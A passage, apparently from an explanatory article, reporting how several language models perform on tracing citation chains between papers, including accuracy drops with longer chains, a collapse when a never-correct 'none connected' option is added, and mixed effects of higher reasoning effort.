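Accuracy fell as the chains got longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 83% and 87% with chains of up to 16 papers and 59% with 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% with 8 papers to 54% with 32. On yes-or-no questions about chains of 16 or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time because they missed paths that existed. This error is the reverse of the one in graph colouring, and a check for invented edges wouldn't catch it.

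In a multiple-choice version, one of four papers was always connected to the starting paper, and GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly 68% of the time. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of the papers was connected, which was never right. Luna's accuracy fell to 14%, and it wrote about half as much. It apparently stopped searching early when the prompt included a negative answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

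More reasoning helped only one of the three models tested at different settings. Luna's accuracy rose from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort, using eight times as many output tokens. At high effort, it solved ten problems it had missed at low effort and still solved all the others it had got right, which would be very unlikely by chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at low effort, 75% at medium and 66% at high. With at most 100 problems per setting, those differences are too small to show whether extra reasoning helped or hurt.
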